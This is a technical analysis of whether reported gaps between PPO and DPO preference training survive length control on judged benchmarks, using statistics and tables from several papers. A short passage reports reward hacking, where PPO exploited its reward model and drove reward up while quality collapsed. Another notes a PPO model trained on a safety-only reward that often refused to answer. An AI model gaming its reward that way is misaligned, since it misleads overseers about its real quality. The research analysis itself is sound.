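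These shares are rough because the 7B model's gain shrinks by only 1.5 points, while a win rate of 9% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about one point if every verdict is a plain win or loss. Still, the gain shrinks at all three model sizes. Length may also account for some of the remaining gain, because answers of 204 and 283 words fall into the same band and are compared with the same references. The test compares DPO with SFT, so it shows how much length can inflate a gain from preference training, but it doesn't show whether PPO's gain would shrink more or less.

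### Small gaps between related models

Supporters of the LC win rate often cite its correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. That figure describes how well it orders 38 models of very different quality, and it is almost unaffected by mistakes between neighbours. The rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Suppose a benchmark put the 38 models into 19 neighbouring pairs and got the order wrong in every one. Each model would be out by one place, so $\sum d^2$ would be 38, and the correlation would still be 0.996. A PPO model and a DPO model trained from the same SFT model are likely to be such neighbours.

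Different forms of length control can also rank closely matched models differently. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) rechecked several rankings on AlpacaEval's prompts with three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One check kept only the prompts where the response's length was within 25% of the baseline's. The other fitted a logistic curve for each model and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length.

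Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers than the larger Qwen3-235B, but it won with every judge before and after both length adjustments, so its lead is hard to attribute to verbosity. Qwen3-235B beat Claude Opus 4.5 with every judge in raw win rate, but its answers averaged 2,577 characters and Claude's averaged 1,471. After length control, the winner depended on the judge and the adjustment. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when lengths were matched, but the logistic curve put Flash ahead, 86.3% to 85.4%.

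The limited number of prompts adds to the uncertainty. Across the benchmarks and judges that Ayyagari tested, between two and seven of the nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks were statistically indistinguishable, mostly because another sample of prompts could have reversed their order. Length control doesn't reduce this sampling error, and the adjustment adds its own error. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) estimates that an LC win rate needs about 400 items per comparison. The paper calculates its standard errors from the raw votes, so they leave out uncertainty in the length coefficient.

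A single lower score can be hard to interpret. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on GPT-4o's labels with DPO on labels that always favoured the larger model's response. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the trained models had similar averages across eleven benchmarks (63.4 and 62.9). However, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did noticeably worse on AlpacaEval 2.

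The paper suggests that length correction is the likely reason. GPT-4o probably favoured longer responses, the model trained on its choices wrote longer answers, and the benchmark then penalised the extra length. The difference in length is plausible because the larger model's responses in the pairs averaged 709 tokens, against 777 for the smaller model's. Always preferring the larger model's response therefore pushed DPO slightly towards shorter answers.

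But this explanation is incomplete. A correct length adjustment removes only the advantage that extra text gained with the judge. That could erase the wordier model's lead, but the model would fall behind only if its answers were worse at equal length or the regression overcorrected. The two models' raw win rates would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model trained on GPT-4o's choices also has the lower raw win rate, length correction can't be the main cause.

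## Do the gaps found on chat tasks survive length control?

Most of the published gaps between PPO and DPO on chat tasks have not been checked with length control. Outside Ivison and colleagues' experiments, papers that compare the two methods directly seldom control for length, and several do not report response lengths. Some include other evidence, such as a second judging prompt or a table of token counts, that suggests which way a correction would move the result.

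### Summaries

The paper that introduced DPO also compared it with PPO, mainly on summaries of Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues trained the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model with each method, using human preferences between summaries. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

The size of DPO's lead over PPO depended partly on the temperature the experimenter chose, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the original model before any fine-tuning, while DPO declined much less.

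Those win rates come from GPT-4 judging with a prompt that calls for a concise summary. Rafailov and colleagues adopted this prompt because GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when asked only which summary better covered the important points. To check both prompts, they compared several models against PPO at temperature 0 and recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to judge the same pairs. The table shows how often PPO's opponent won.

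| Opponent | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

Asking for concision raised DPO's win rate from 47% to 54%, closer to the human result. That is a difference of only about ten verdicts on about 150 pairs, and neither rate is distinguishable from a tie. The human figure is more precise, though its standard error is still between three and four points.

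One would expect this shift if PPO's summaries were longer than DPO's. Rafailov and colleagues published no average lengths, but they printed three pairs of summaries. PPO's summary is longer in two pairs (48 words to 33, and 39 to 22) and shorter in the third (36 to 39), but three pairs are too few to establish a difference in average length.

The simple prompt agreed with individual human judgements slightly more often than the concise one, 70% of the time against 67%, but its overall win rate was further from the human win rate because its mistakes favoured PPO more heavily. Based on the published percentages, GPT-4 with the simple prompt sided with PPO against a human judge in roughly 20 of every 100 cases, and with DPO against a human judge in roughly 10. With the concise prompt, the figures were about 18 and 15.

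GPT-4 also preferred PPO's summaries to the SFT model's more often than people did. People preferred PPO's 57% of the time, a lead that could be due to chance with only 122 judgements. GPT-4 preferred them 73% of the time with the simple prompt and 68% with the concise one, so asking for concision removed only part of the difference between GPT-4 and people.

Rafailov and colleagues then had the same models summarise news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO won 23%. GPT-4 judged the summaries using the concise prompt, and no humans checked its judgments, so the effect of length on this larger gap is unknown.

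"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" uses a rough stand-in for PPO on dialogue: the best of 128 responses, as ranked by a reward model. It does so because the public PPO model it tested didn't beat a Pythia model without preference training at any prompt or temperature tried. DPO did about as well as the stand-in or better, but this doesn't measure a gap between DPO and PPO.

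One of their experiments used no judges. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's score. A judge's preference for longer responses can't explain that result. But both methods were optimizing the same objective, so PPO's failure to match DPO even with the true reward suggests that its training had not found the best solution.

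### A comparison in which DPO wrote less

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does report response lengths. It introduces P3O, which generates two responses to each prompt and learns from the difference in their rewards. The paper compares P3O with PPO and online DPO, which trains on newly generated responses, as iterative DPO does. All three methods used the same reward model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

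| | SFT model | PPO | Online DPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 113 | 109 | 89 | 80 |
| Average reward | −1.20 | −0.61 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| KL divergence from SFT model | 0 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 9.8 |

GPT-4 preferred P3O to PPO 57.0% of the time, and online DPO to P3O 45.4% of the time. If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, these two figures imply a result for online DPO against PPO:

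$$\log\frac{0.570}{0.430} + \log\frac{0.454}{0.546} = 0.282 - 0.185 = 0.097, \qquad \sigma(0.097) = 52.4\%$$

DPO has a very slight lead, with answers about a fifth shorter than PPO's. If GPT-4 favoured longer answers here, that preference helped PPO, and length control would widen DPO's lead. The SFT model wrote the longest answers and still lost to P3O 69.3% of the time, so length alone was not enough to win.

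However, a model with a low average length can still win on prompts where it writes more, and only a prompt-by-prompt analysis such as AlpacaEval's regression would detect this. For example, when a user asked for help understanding bitcoin, PPO replied with a six-word question and DPO with a slightly longer one, while P3O wrote a paragraph. GPT-4 preferred the paragraph because it contained information.

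Other choices in the experiment could bias the comparison in either direction. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for the other methods, which should favour PPO. But they sampled at temperature 1, where PPO had done badly in Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiment. DPO also moved much further from the SFT model than PPO did, so the experiment compared them at different points in the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

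### PPO's lead on dialogue

Xu and colleagues used the same dialogue data but reached the opposite ranking. They trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, DPO and iterative DPO, then used Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue prompt to have GPT-4 judge only which response was more helpful. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | DPO wins |
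|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

GPT-4's percentages are also counts, because the test used just 100 randomly chosen prompts. A simple test of whether PPO really wins more often than it loses divides the difference between wins and losses by the square root of their sum:

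$$z_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{42-30}{\sqrt{42+30}} = 1.41, \qquad z_{\mathrm{iterative}} = \frac{36-28}{\sqrt{36+28}} = 1.00$$

Neither result is significant at the 5% level, which requires a z-score of 1.96. With the same percentages, the comparison with DPO would have needed about 190 prompts to reach that threshold, and the comparison with iterative DPO about 380. A study designed to detect gaps of this size reliably would need roughly twice as many.

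Human judges also preferred PPO, but not by enough to remove the doubt. Assuming they also judged 100 pairs, $z$ is 1.86 for their preference for PPO over DPO, just under the significance threshold, and 0.59 for PPO over iterative DPO. People and GPT-4 agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with about 35% expected by chance.

Xu and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens during training but did not report average lengths or control for length. PPO beat DPO 56% of the time if a tie counts as half a win, which is a log-odds advantage of 0.24. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in more detail, its log-odds on AlpacaEval rose by 0.59. A length effect less than half as strong would account for all of PPO's lead over DPO. People also tend to prefer longer answers, so the human verdicts don't rule out this explanation.

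PPO's lead looks smaller when each model is compared with a common opponent. Against the chosen responses in the dataset, PPO won 57% of the time, and DPO and iterative DPO each won 55%. Against the SFT model, PPO won 58%, DPO 53% and iterative DPO 54%. PPO came first in both comparisons, which is mild evidence of a real advantage, but 100 prompts are too few to separate models this close.

Xu and colleagues also scored the responses with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was not used in training. The SFT model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. By this measure, DPO achieved about two-fifths of PPO's improvement over the SFT model, and iterative DPO almost four-fifths.

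An outside reward model is a useful check because PPO can learn to exploit the particular errors of the reward model it trains on, but it doesn't control for length. If the outside model Xu and colleagues used has the same length bias as the ordinary reward model in *ODIN*, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it appears.

PPO's lead also depends on the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.05 or 0.1, PPO was ahead of DPO by about 0.11 on the outside reward model. A stronger penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.2, kept PPO closer to the SFT model. PPO's score then fell to 0.629 and DPO's to 0.597, so the lead shrank to 0.03.

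### Safety and helpfulness

Xu and colleagues also compared PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF, whose pairs carry separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Two scoring models released with the dataset, neither used in training, rated the responses. In the main results for Llama-2-7B, PPO had a safety rate of 99.5% and a helpfulness score of 1.69, while DPO had 95.8% and −2.86. Helpfulness was measured relative to Beaver, a model that came with the dataset.

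The models in these two rows were trained on different data. PPO used all the pairs, but Xu and colleagues had filtered DPO's data to keep only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Their appendix shows how the filtering affects each method.

| Pairs removed | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Both responses unsafe | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
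| Both unsafe, or both safe | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

PPO is clearly better in the first two rows. In the third, DPO is far more helpful and about equally safe. The reward model learns helpfulness from pairs with two safe responses, and without them it rewarded only safety. PPO optimized for that reward, and the resulting model often refused to answer.

The starting models also differed slightly, because DPO's runs in this table began from an SFT model with extra training on safe responses. When PPO began from that model and used all the pairs, it reached a helpfulness score of 4.47 and a safety rate of 99.6%, so its lead on the full data is larger than the table shows.

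Length could affect this comparison in either direction. Refusals are short, so a helpfulness scoring model may give them low scores partly for their brevity, though refusing a harmless request deserves a low score anyway. Without response lengths, the effect of brevity can't be separated from the effect of refusing. But a safety gap of nearly 28 percentage points on the same data is hard to attribute to a bias toward longer answers.

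### Fresh responses or a different algorithm?

The clearest length-controlled gaps come from Zhang and colleagues, who were studying formatting rather than ranking the methods. They trained the same Llama-3-8B SFT model three ways, using one reward model that they had deliberately biased towards bold text and lists. Offline DPO used a single batch of the SFT model's responses to about 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and generated new responses in each. PPO generated responses throughout training.

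On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 10.2% for the SFT model, 21.4% for offline DPO, 28.8% for PPO and 33.1% for iterative DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so PPO's lead over offline DPO is statistically clear, but its deficit to iterative DPO is borderline.

The round-by-round results for iterative DPO suggest why. After the first round, which used a third of the prompts, it scored 20.7%, almost the same as offline DPO trained on all of them. Tripling the data from the SFT model therefore added very little, but training on new responses from the improved model raised the score to 28.3% in the second round and 33.1% in the third. This fits the view that fresh data matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

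The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data, though. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reference model after each round, which allowed iterative DPO to move further from the SFT model. PPO was also less constrained, with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01 compared with 0.1 for DPO. Some of the gain may therefore come from weaker constraints on moving away from the SFT model.

Other groups' models give more reason to doubt any ranking of PPO and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues cite scores of 33.4% for a PPO model from OpenRLHF and 31.3% for an iterative DPO model from RLHFlow. Both started from the same SFT model but used reward models trained on more preference data. The OpenRLHF model's score differs from that of Zhang and colleagues' PPO model by 4.6 points, slightly more than the 4.3 points between their own PPO and iterative DPO models.

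Length control also does not adjust for formatting, which differs widely among the three models. Bold text appeared in 4.2% of offline DPO's responses, 22.7% of PPO's and 26.9% of iterative DPO's. GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% preference for bold text corresponds to log-odds of 2.14.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the three models' answers are equally good, and bold text adds 2.14 to the log-odds of winning. If a share $s$ of a model's answers contain bold text and the others have log-odds $c$, its win rate is

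$$(1-s)\,\sigma(c) + s\,\sigma(c+2.14)$$

Setting $c$ to −1.42 reproduces offline DPO's score. The same value then gives a prediction for each of the other models.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Predicted win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 21% (fitted) | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 30% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 32% | 33.1% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9% | 23% | 33.4% |
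| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 39% | 31.3% |

For Zhang and colleagues' models, bold text alone could explain the whole gap. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because it ignores any bold text in the baseline's answers. It also fails badly for the other two models. OpenRLHF's PPO model used less than a fifth as much bold text as RLHFlow's iterative DPO model but scored higher, so a model can evidently score well without much of it. The gap between PPO and offline DPO remains after length control, but it may still be partly an artifact of the AI judge.

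Zhang and colleagues published no raw win rates for these models, so we cannot tell whether length control made the gaps larger or smaller.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) reports length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval's prompts of 51.9% for PPO and 44.7% for DPO. It also notes that DPO was more prone to long responses. The seven-point gap in PPO's favour would be important if the test were sound.

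It deserves little weight for two reasons. The "PPO" is an offline variant that came with the code for another method, so it lacks the fresh responses that distinguish PPO from DPO. The judge was a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, much weaker than the GPT-4 models usually used. The Pythia judge rated small models trained on HH-RLHF about equal to GPT-4 Turbo, but on the standard leaderboard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, even GPT-3.5 Turbo had a length-controlled win rate of only 19.3%.

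An experiment on PPO alone is more informative. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, changing only how PPO obtained or transformed its reward. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on AlpacaEval's prompts.

| PPO's reward | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average length |
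|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unmodified reward model | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| *ODIN*'s quality score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Log-sigmoid of the reward | 53.8% | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Average of several reward models | 63.2% | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Reward rescaled to its running range | 70.9% | 67.0% | 1,159 |

The highest length-controlled win rate, 70.8%, came from Fu and colleagues' own method, which turns the reward into the probability of beating a reference response. PPO with an unmodified reward did so badly because it exploited the reward model. Its reward kept rising during training while its win rate collapsed. Fu and colleagues evaluated every model after one full pass through the data, so some of the failed runs would have scored better if they had been stopped earlier.

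The log-sigmoid version beat the SFT model in raw win rate but lost to it once the regression adjusted for its answers being over 70% longer. PPO's results vary so much across the table's rows that a DPO model trained on the same data could have looked far worse or far better than PPO, depending on which row the experimenter used. Fu and colleagues also ran DPO, on HH-RLHF, and concluded that it was already highly effective on preference datasets.

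Other recent papers report both win rates but compare DPO with its own variants. They still show how much length control changes the gap between two closely related training methods. *AlphaPO* (2025) includes results for DPO and SimPO on several models. *MaPPO* (2025) compares iterative DPO with the paper's own method, which is a variant of DPO despite its name.

| Comparison | Raw gap | LC gap | Difference in average length |
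|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 7.8 | +15% |
| SimPO over DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 2.9 | −7% |
| The same, with pairs labelled by the ArmoRM reward model | 0.9 | 4.5 | −9% |
| MaPPO over iterative DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.1 | 5.3 | −3% |

Length control moved these gaps by between 0.2 and 3.5 points, always in favour of the method with shorter responses. On Llama-3, SimPO was tied on raw win rate but led by 2.9 points after length control, although that lead is not decisive because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A PPO–DPO gap of two or three points in raw win rate could easily vanish or change sign with length control, while a gap of nine or ten would probably survive unless the lengths differed much more than they do here.

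Length control can change scores far more than it changes the gap between PPO and DPO. Iterative DPO's win rate on Qwen2.5 fell from 57.0% to 33.8% after length control. Comparing one paper's raw win rate for PPO with another's length-controlled rate for DPO would produce a spurious gap of more than twenty points.

Ordinary variation between experiments is also as large as some of the gaps in dispute. *AlphaPO* reports a length-controlled win rate of 39.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, while *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports 41.8%. Using more prompts than Xu and colleagues did doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. In *AdaDPO* (2026), DPO scored 42.9% on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and a variant with more balanced updates scored 41.5%, but their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlapped.

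### The state of each gap

In the table, "survives" means that a gap remains in the length-controlled figures, whatever its size was before.

| Comparison | Reported result | Under length control |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues | PPO beats DPO 53–47 with GPT-4's simple prompt | Reverses to 46–54 when the prompt asks for concision; no statistical control |
| News summaries, Rafailov and colleagues | DPO 36%, PPO 26% | Untested |
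| Dialogue, Wu and colleagues | Online DPO slightly ahead of PPO, by inference | Untested; DPO's answers were shorter |
| Dialogue, Xu and colleagues | PPO beats DPO 42–30 | Untested; not statistically significant |
| Dialogue, Xu and colleagues | PPO beats iterative DPO 36–28 | Untested; not statistically significant |
| Safety data, Xu and colleagues | PPO safer and more helpful on the full data | Untested |
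| AlpacaEval 2, Zhang and colleagues | PPO 28.8%, offline DPO 21.4% | Survives; formatting not controlled |
| AlpacaEval 2, Zhang and colleagues | Iterative DPO 33.1%, PPO 28.8% | Survives, but another PPO model scored 33.4% |
| AlpacaEval prompts, *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* | Offline PPO variant 51.9%, DPO 44.7% | Survives, with a weak judge |

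## What did the matched comparison on eleven benchmarks find?

PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points in the comparison that Ivison and colleagues published in June 2024. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five sets of preference pairs, then scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Only two of the eleven use an LLM judge to calculate a win rate, so a judge's bias toward long answers can distort the results much less here than in a study that relies on AlpacaEval alone. But the lead is small and very uneven, because one safety result on one dataset accounts for 60% of it.

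### The experiment

Every run started from TÜLU 2 13B, an SFT model that the Allen Institute for AI had built from Meta's Llama 2 with about 326,000 example answers. The preference pairs came from five sources:

- Stack Exchange, where votes on question-and-answer sites decide which response is better
- Chatbot Arena, with visitors' votes from 2023
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data
- Nectar, in which GPT-4 ranked responses from several models
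- UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored each response on several aspects and the higher average won

Ivison and colleagues cut Stack Exchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar to 60,908 pairs each, the size of UltraFeedback. For PPO, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and took the prompts from the same dataset, so the only extra data PPO had was the responses it generated.

| Category | Benchmarks | What they test |
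|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, Big-Bench Hard | School mathematics, logic and language puzzles |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Short programs |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | Avoiding toxic text; refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval | Open-ended requests, and instructions a script can check |

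The overall score is the plain average of the six category scores, so the benchmarks have different weights. MMLU and TruthfulQA each count for a sixth of the overall score, and AlpacaEval 1 counts for an eighteenth. If the AlpacaEval 1 judge's preference for long answers gave PPO five extra points on that benchmark, its overall score would rise by less than 0.3 points. If every benchmark had equal weight, PPO's lead would be about 1.0 points instead of 0.7.

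### Where the lead comes from

The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's for each dataset.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
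| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points over DPO comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on average. Training on Chatbot Arena's votes lowered the SFT model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO, so PPO's 12.1-point lead there reflects a smaller loss of safety. PPO may be more robust to votes that reward unsafe answers, or it may only have moved less far towards such answers. If the two methods had tied on safety for this dataset, PPO's overall lead would have been 0.3 points.

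Nectar also accounts for most of the average differences between PPO and DPO in reasoning and truthfulness. PPO scored 5.4 points higher than DPO in reasoning on Nectar, compared with an average of 0.3 points higher on the other datasets. It scored 8.0 points lower in truthfulness, compared with an average of 1.1 points lower on the others. DPO's results on Nectar were odd because its truthfulness score was far above the SFT model's, at 68.1 compared with 56.6, while its coding score fell from 45.1 to 39.0. PPO changed both scores less, to 60.1 for truthfulness and 45.6 for coding.

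PPO gained in truthfulness only on UltraFeedback, where the TruthfulQA results call for some caution. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced TÜLU 2, reported that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA and left that test out of comparisons involving models trained on the dataset. If any of those prompts remained in the 2024 data, both methods would have used them in training, but PPO would also have trained the model on its own answers to them.

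PPO's lead over DPO was most consistent in coding, where it held on all five datasets. Part of that lead came from DPO lowering the coding score. Averaged over the datasets, DPO scored 1.6 points below the SFT model, while PPO scored 1.3 points above it. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their steps on mathematics problems, even without worked examples in the prompt, and they suggest that this explains PPO's gain in reasoning. If so, PPO's answers to these problems may well be longer, but the extra text is useful, because a fixed check marks the final answer.

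### Is the overall lead statistically significant?

Ivison and colleagues support the overall lead with a paired t-test, but they do not state what they paired. They could have paired datasets, benchmarks or individual questions, and each choice would test something different.

The simplest version pairs the two overall scores for each dataset. The five differences are 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.51:

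$$t = \frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.0$$

Five differences give four degrees of freedom, so $t$ must exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level. PPO's lead meets this threshold, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.3 points.

The result is fragile, however. The overall scores are rounded to one decimal place, and recalculating the five differences from the category scores gives 0.52, 1.27, 0.03, 0.32 and 1.22. With these differences, $t$ is 2.7, just short of the threshold. Another table in the appendix lists the UltraFeedback PPO setup at 61.7 instead of 62.2. With that figure, PPO's lead on UltraFeedback shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.7, and the average lead to about 0.6.

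The calculation also treats the five datasets as a sample from all the datasets somebody might use. It doesn't cover other benchmarks or starting models, because all ten trained models started from the same SFT model and answered the same questions. PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but it is much less clear how large that advantage is or whether it would appear with another starting model.

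### AlpacaEval 2 rose while its category did not

PPO's largest lead over DPO on a judged benchmark was an average of 3.4 points, on AlpacaEval 2. Ivison and colleagues state in their appendix that they used the length-controlled win rate, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain this lead.

Most of the 3.4 points seem to come from UltraFeedback. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B* lists length-controlled win rates of 10.4% for the SFT model and 16.0% for a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback. PPO with the 13-billion-parameter reward model reached 26.1%, about ten points more than DPO. If this DPO model is the one in the matched comparison, PPO's average lead on the other four datasets was less than two points.

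The instruction-following category as a whole barely moved, although AlpacaEval 2 is one of its three tests. PPO must therefore have lost ground on the other two. Suppose the three tests have equal weight. The category's average change was 0.1, so the three changes add up to about 0.3, and

$$\Delta_{\text{AlpacaEval 1}} + \Delta_{\text{IFEval}} \approx 0.3 - 3.4 = -3.1$$

PPO scored about 3 points lower than DPO on IFEval if the two did equally well on AlpacaEval 1. The gap was larger if PPO did better on AlpacaEval 1, which seems likely because both versions of AlpacaEval use the same instructions. This is an inference, and Ivison and colleagues do not report an average IFEval loss of that size.

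The SFT model's scores support the assumption of equal weights. It scored 78.9 on AlpacaEval 1 and 43.4 on IFEval. Together with the model card's 10.4 for AlpacaEval 2, these average 44.2, the published category score. The appendix also lists an AlpacaEval 2 score of 5.0, which would give an average of 42.4. The 5.0 is probably the raw win rate, because it is close to the one Hu and colleagues measured for the same model.

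The two tests measure different things. A model can get a high rating from GPT-4 with a fuller, better-organised answer and still ignore an instruction to use exactly three paragraphs, which counts as a failure on IFEval. PPO seems to have made the model better at writing answers that GPT-4 rates highly and worse at following such instructions.

Length control may also not have removed all of the length effect. Ivison and colleagues did not publish response lengths for the matched models. In their earlier work on TÜLU 2, they reported that the 13B DPO model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,414 characters, well below GPT-4 Turbo's average. The PPO models apparently wrote much more. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, described them in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high length-controlled scores, and took them as a warning against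 trusting AlpacaEval blindly.

If PPO's answers were nearly always longer than the baseline's, the regression could have attributed some of the effect of length to quality. It also does not adjust for formatting. So although the ten-point lead on UltraFeedback is too large to dismiss as an effect of length, it does not show that people would prefer PPO's answers by the same margin.

### A weaker KL penalty and longer training

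Ivison and colleagues ran two further experiments with PPO. They varied the strength of the KL penalty in one, and trained for three passes through the prompts instead of one in the other. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising as the model moved further from the SFT model, while scores on GSM8K or IFEval fell.

They attribute the result of the KL sweep to GPT-4 both labelling UltraFeedback and judging AlpacaEval, since a looser KL penalty lets PPO move further towards GPT-4's preferences.

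This explanation fits the data, but the sweep cannot confirm it because it had no unrelated judge. Training may instead have traded worse mathematics for chat answers that really were better, in which case human judges would agree with GPT-4. Training on a related model's labels also does not guarantee a high score. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, DPO trained with GPT-4o's labels had a weak AlpacaEval 2 result.

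DPO shows a similar trade-off. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports that DPO reached its highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with $\beta$ at 0.01, a setting that only very weakly keeps the model close to the reference model. That model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks was 1.5% below the average for MMPO, the paper's own method. The win rates were averaged over two judges, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single judge.

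So the gap between PPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2 depends on how far the experimenter lets each method move the model from the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues normally used $\beta = 0.05$ for PPO, and $\beta = 0.1$ with three passes through the pairs for DPO. These settings leave the two models at different distances from the SFT model. A fairer test would run both methods at several strengths and compare their AlpacaEval 2 scores at equal GSM8K or IFEval scores.

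### Tuning and the reward

The two methods had different tuning histories. For DPO, the group already had an established recipe, which it had adopted for TÜLU 2 from Zephyr, an earlier open model. That recipe worked at three model sizes with little change. For PPO, the group had to build a working implementation and find settings for it, including the strength of the KL penalty. Searching over settings tends to help the method being tuned, especially if the same benchmarks are used to choose the settings and report the final scores. But PPO has more settings that can go wrong, so a comparison without any tuning would probably have been unfair to it.

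Ivison and colleagues also gave PPO's reward a penalty that DPO's loss does not have. It applied to truncated answers, which reached the length limit before the model had finished. The penalty trains the model to finish within the limit, which can matter on a test such as GSM8K, where an unfinished solution may contain no final answer. It doesn't apply to wordy answers that end before the limit, so it offers little protection against length bias.

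With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO's overall score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, and its length-controlled win rate only from 26.1% to 26.7%. Its GSM8K accuracy reached 58.0%, compared with 50.5% for DPO. The larger reward model worked better with a weaker penalty. This run therefore also lowered $\beta$ to 0.0325, so the gain isn't due to the reward model alone.

*Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO* (Lambert, 2024), the slides for a talk on these experiments, reports that reasoning improved but some other scores declined, although improvement was expected across the board. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training helped on some reasoning and coding tests, but not reliably. One slide sums up the project: "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

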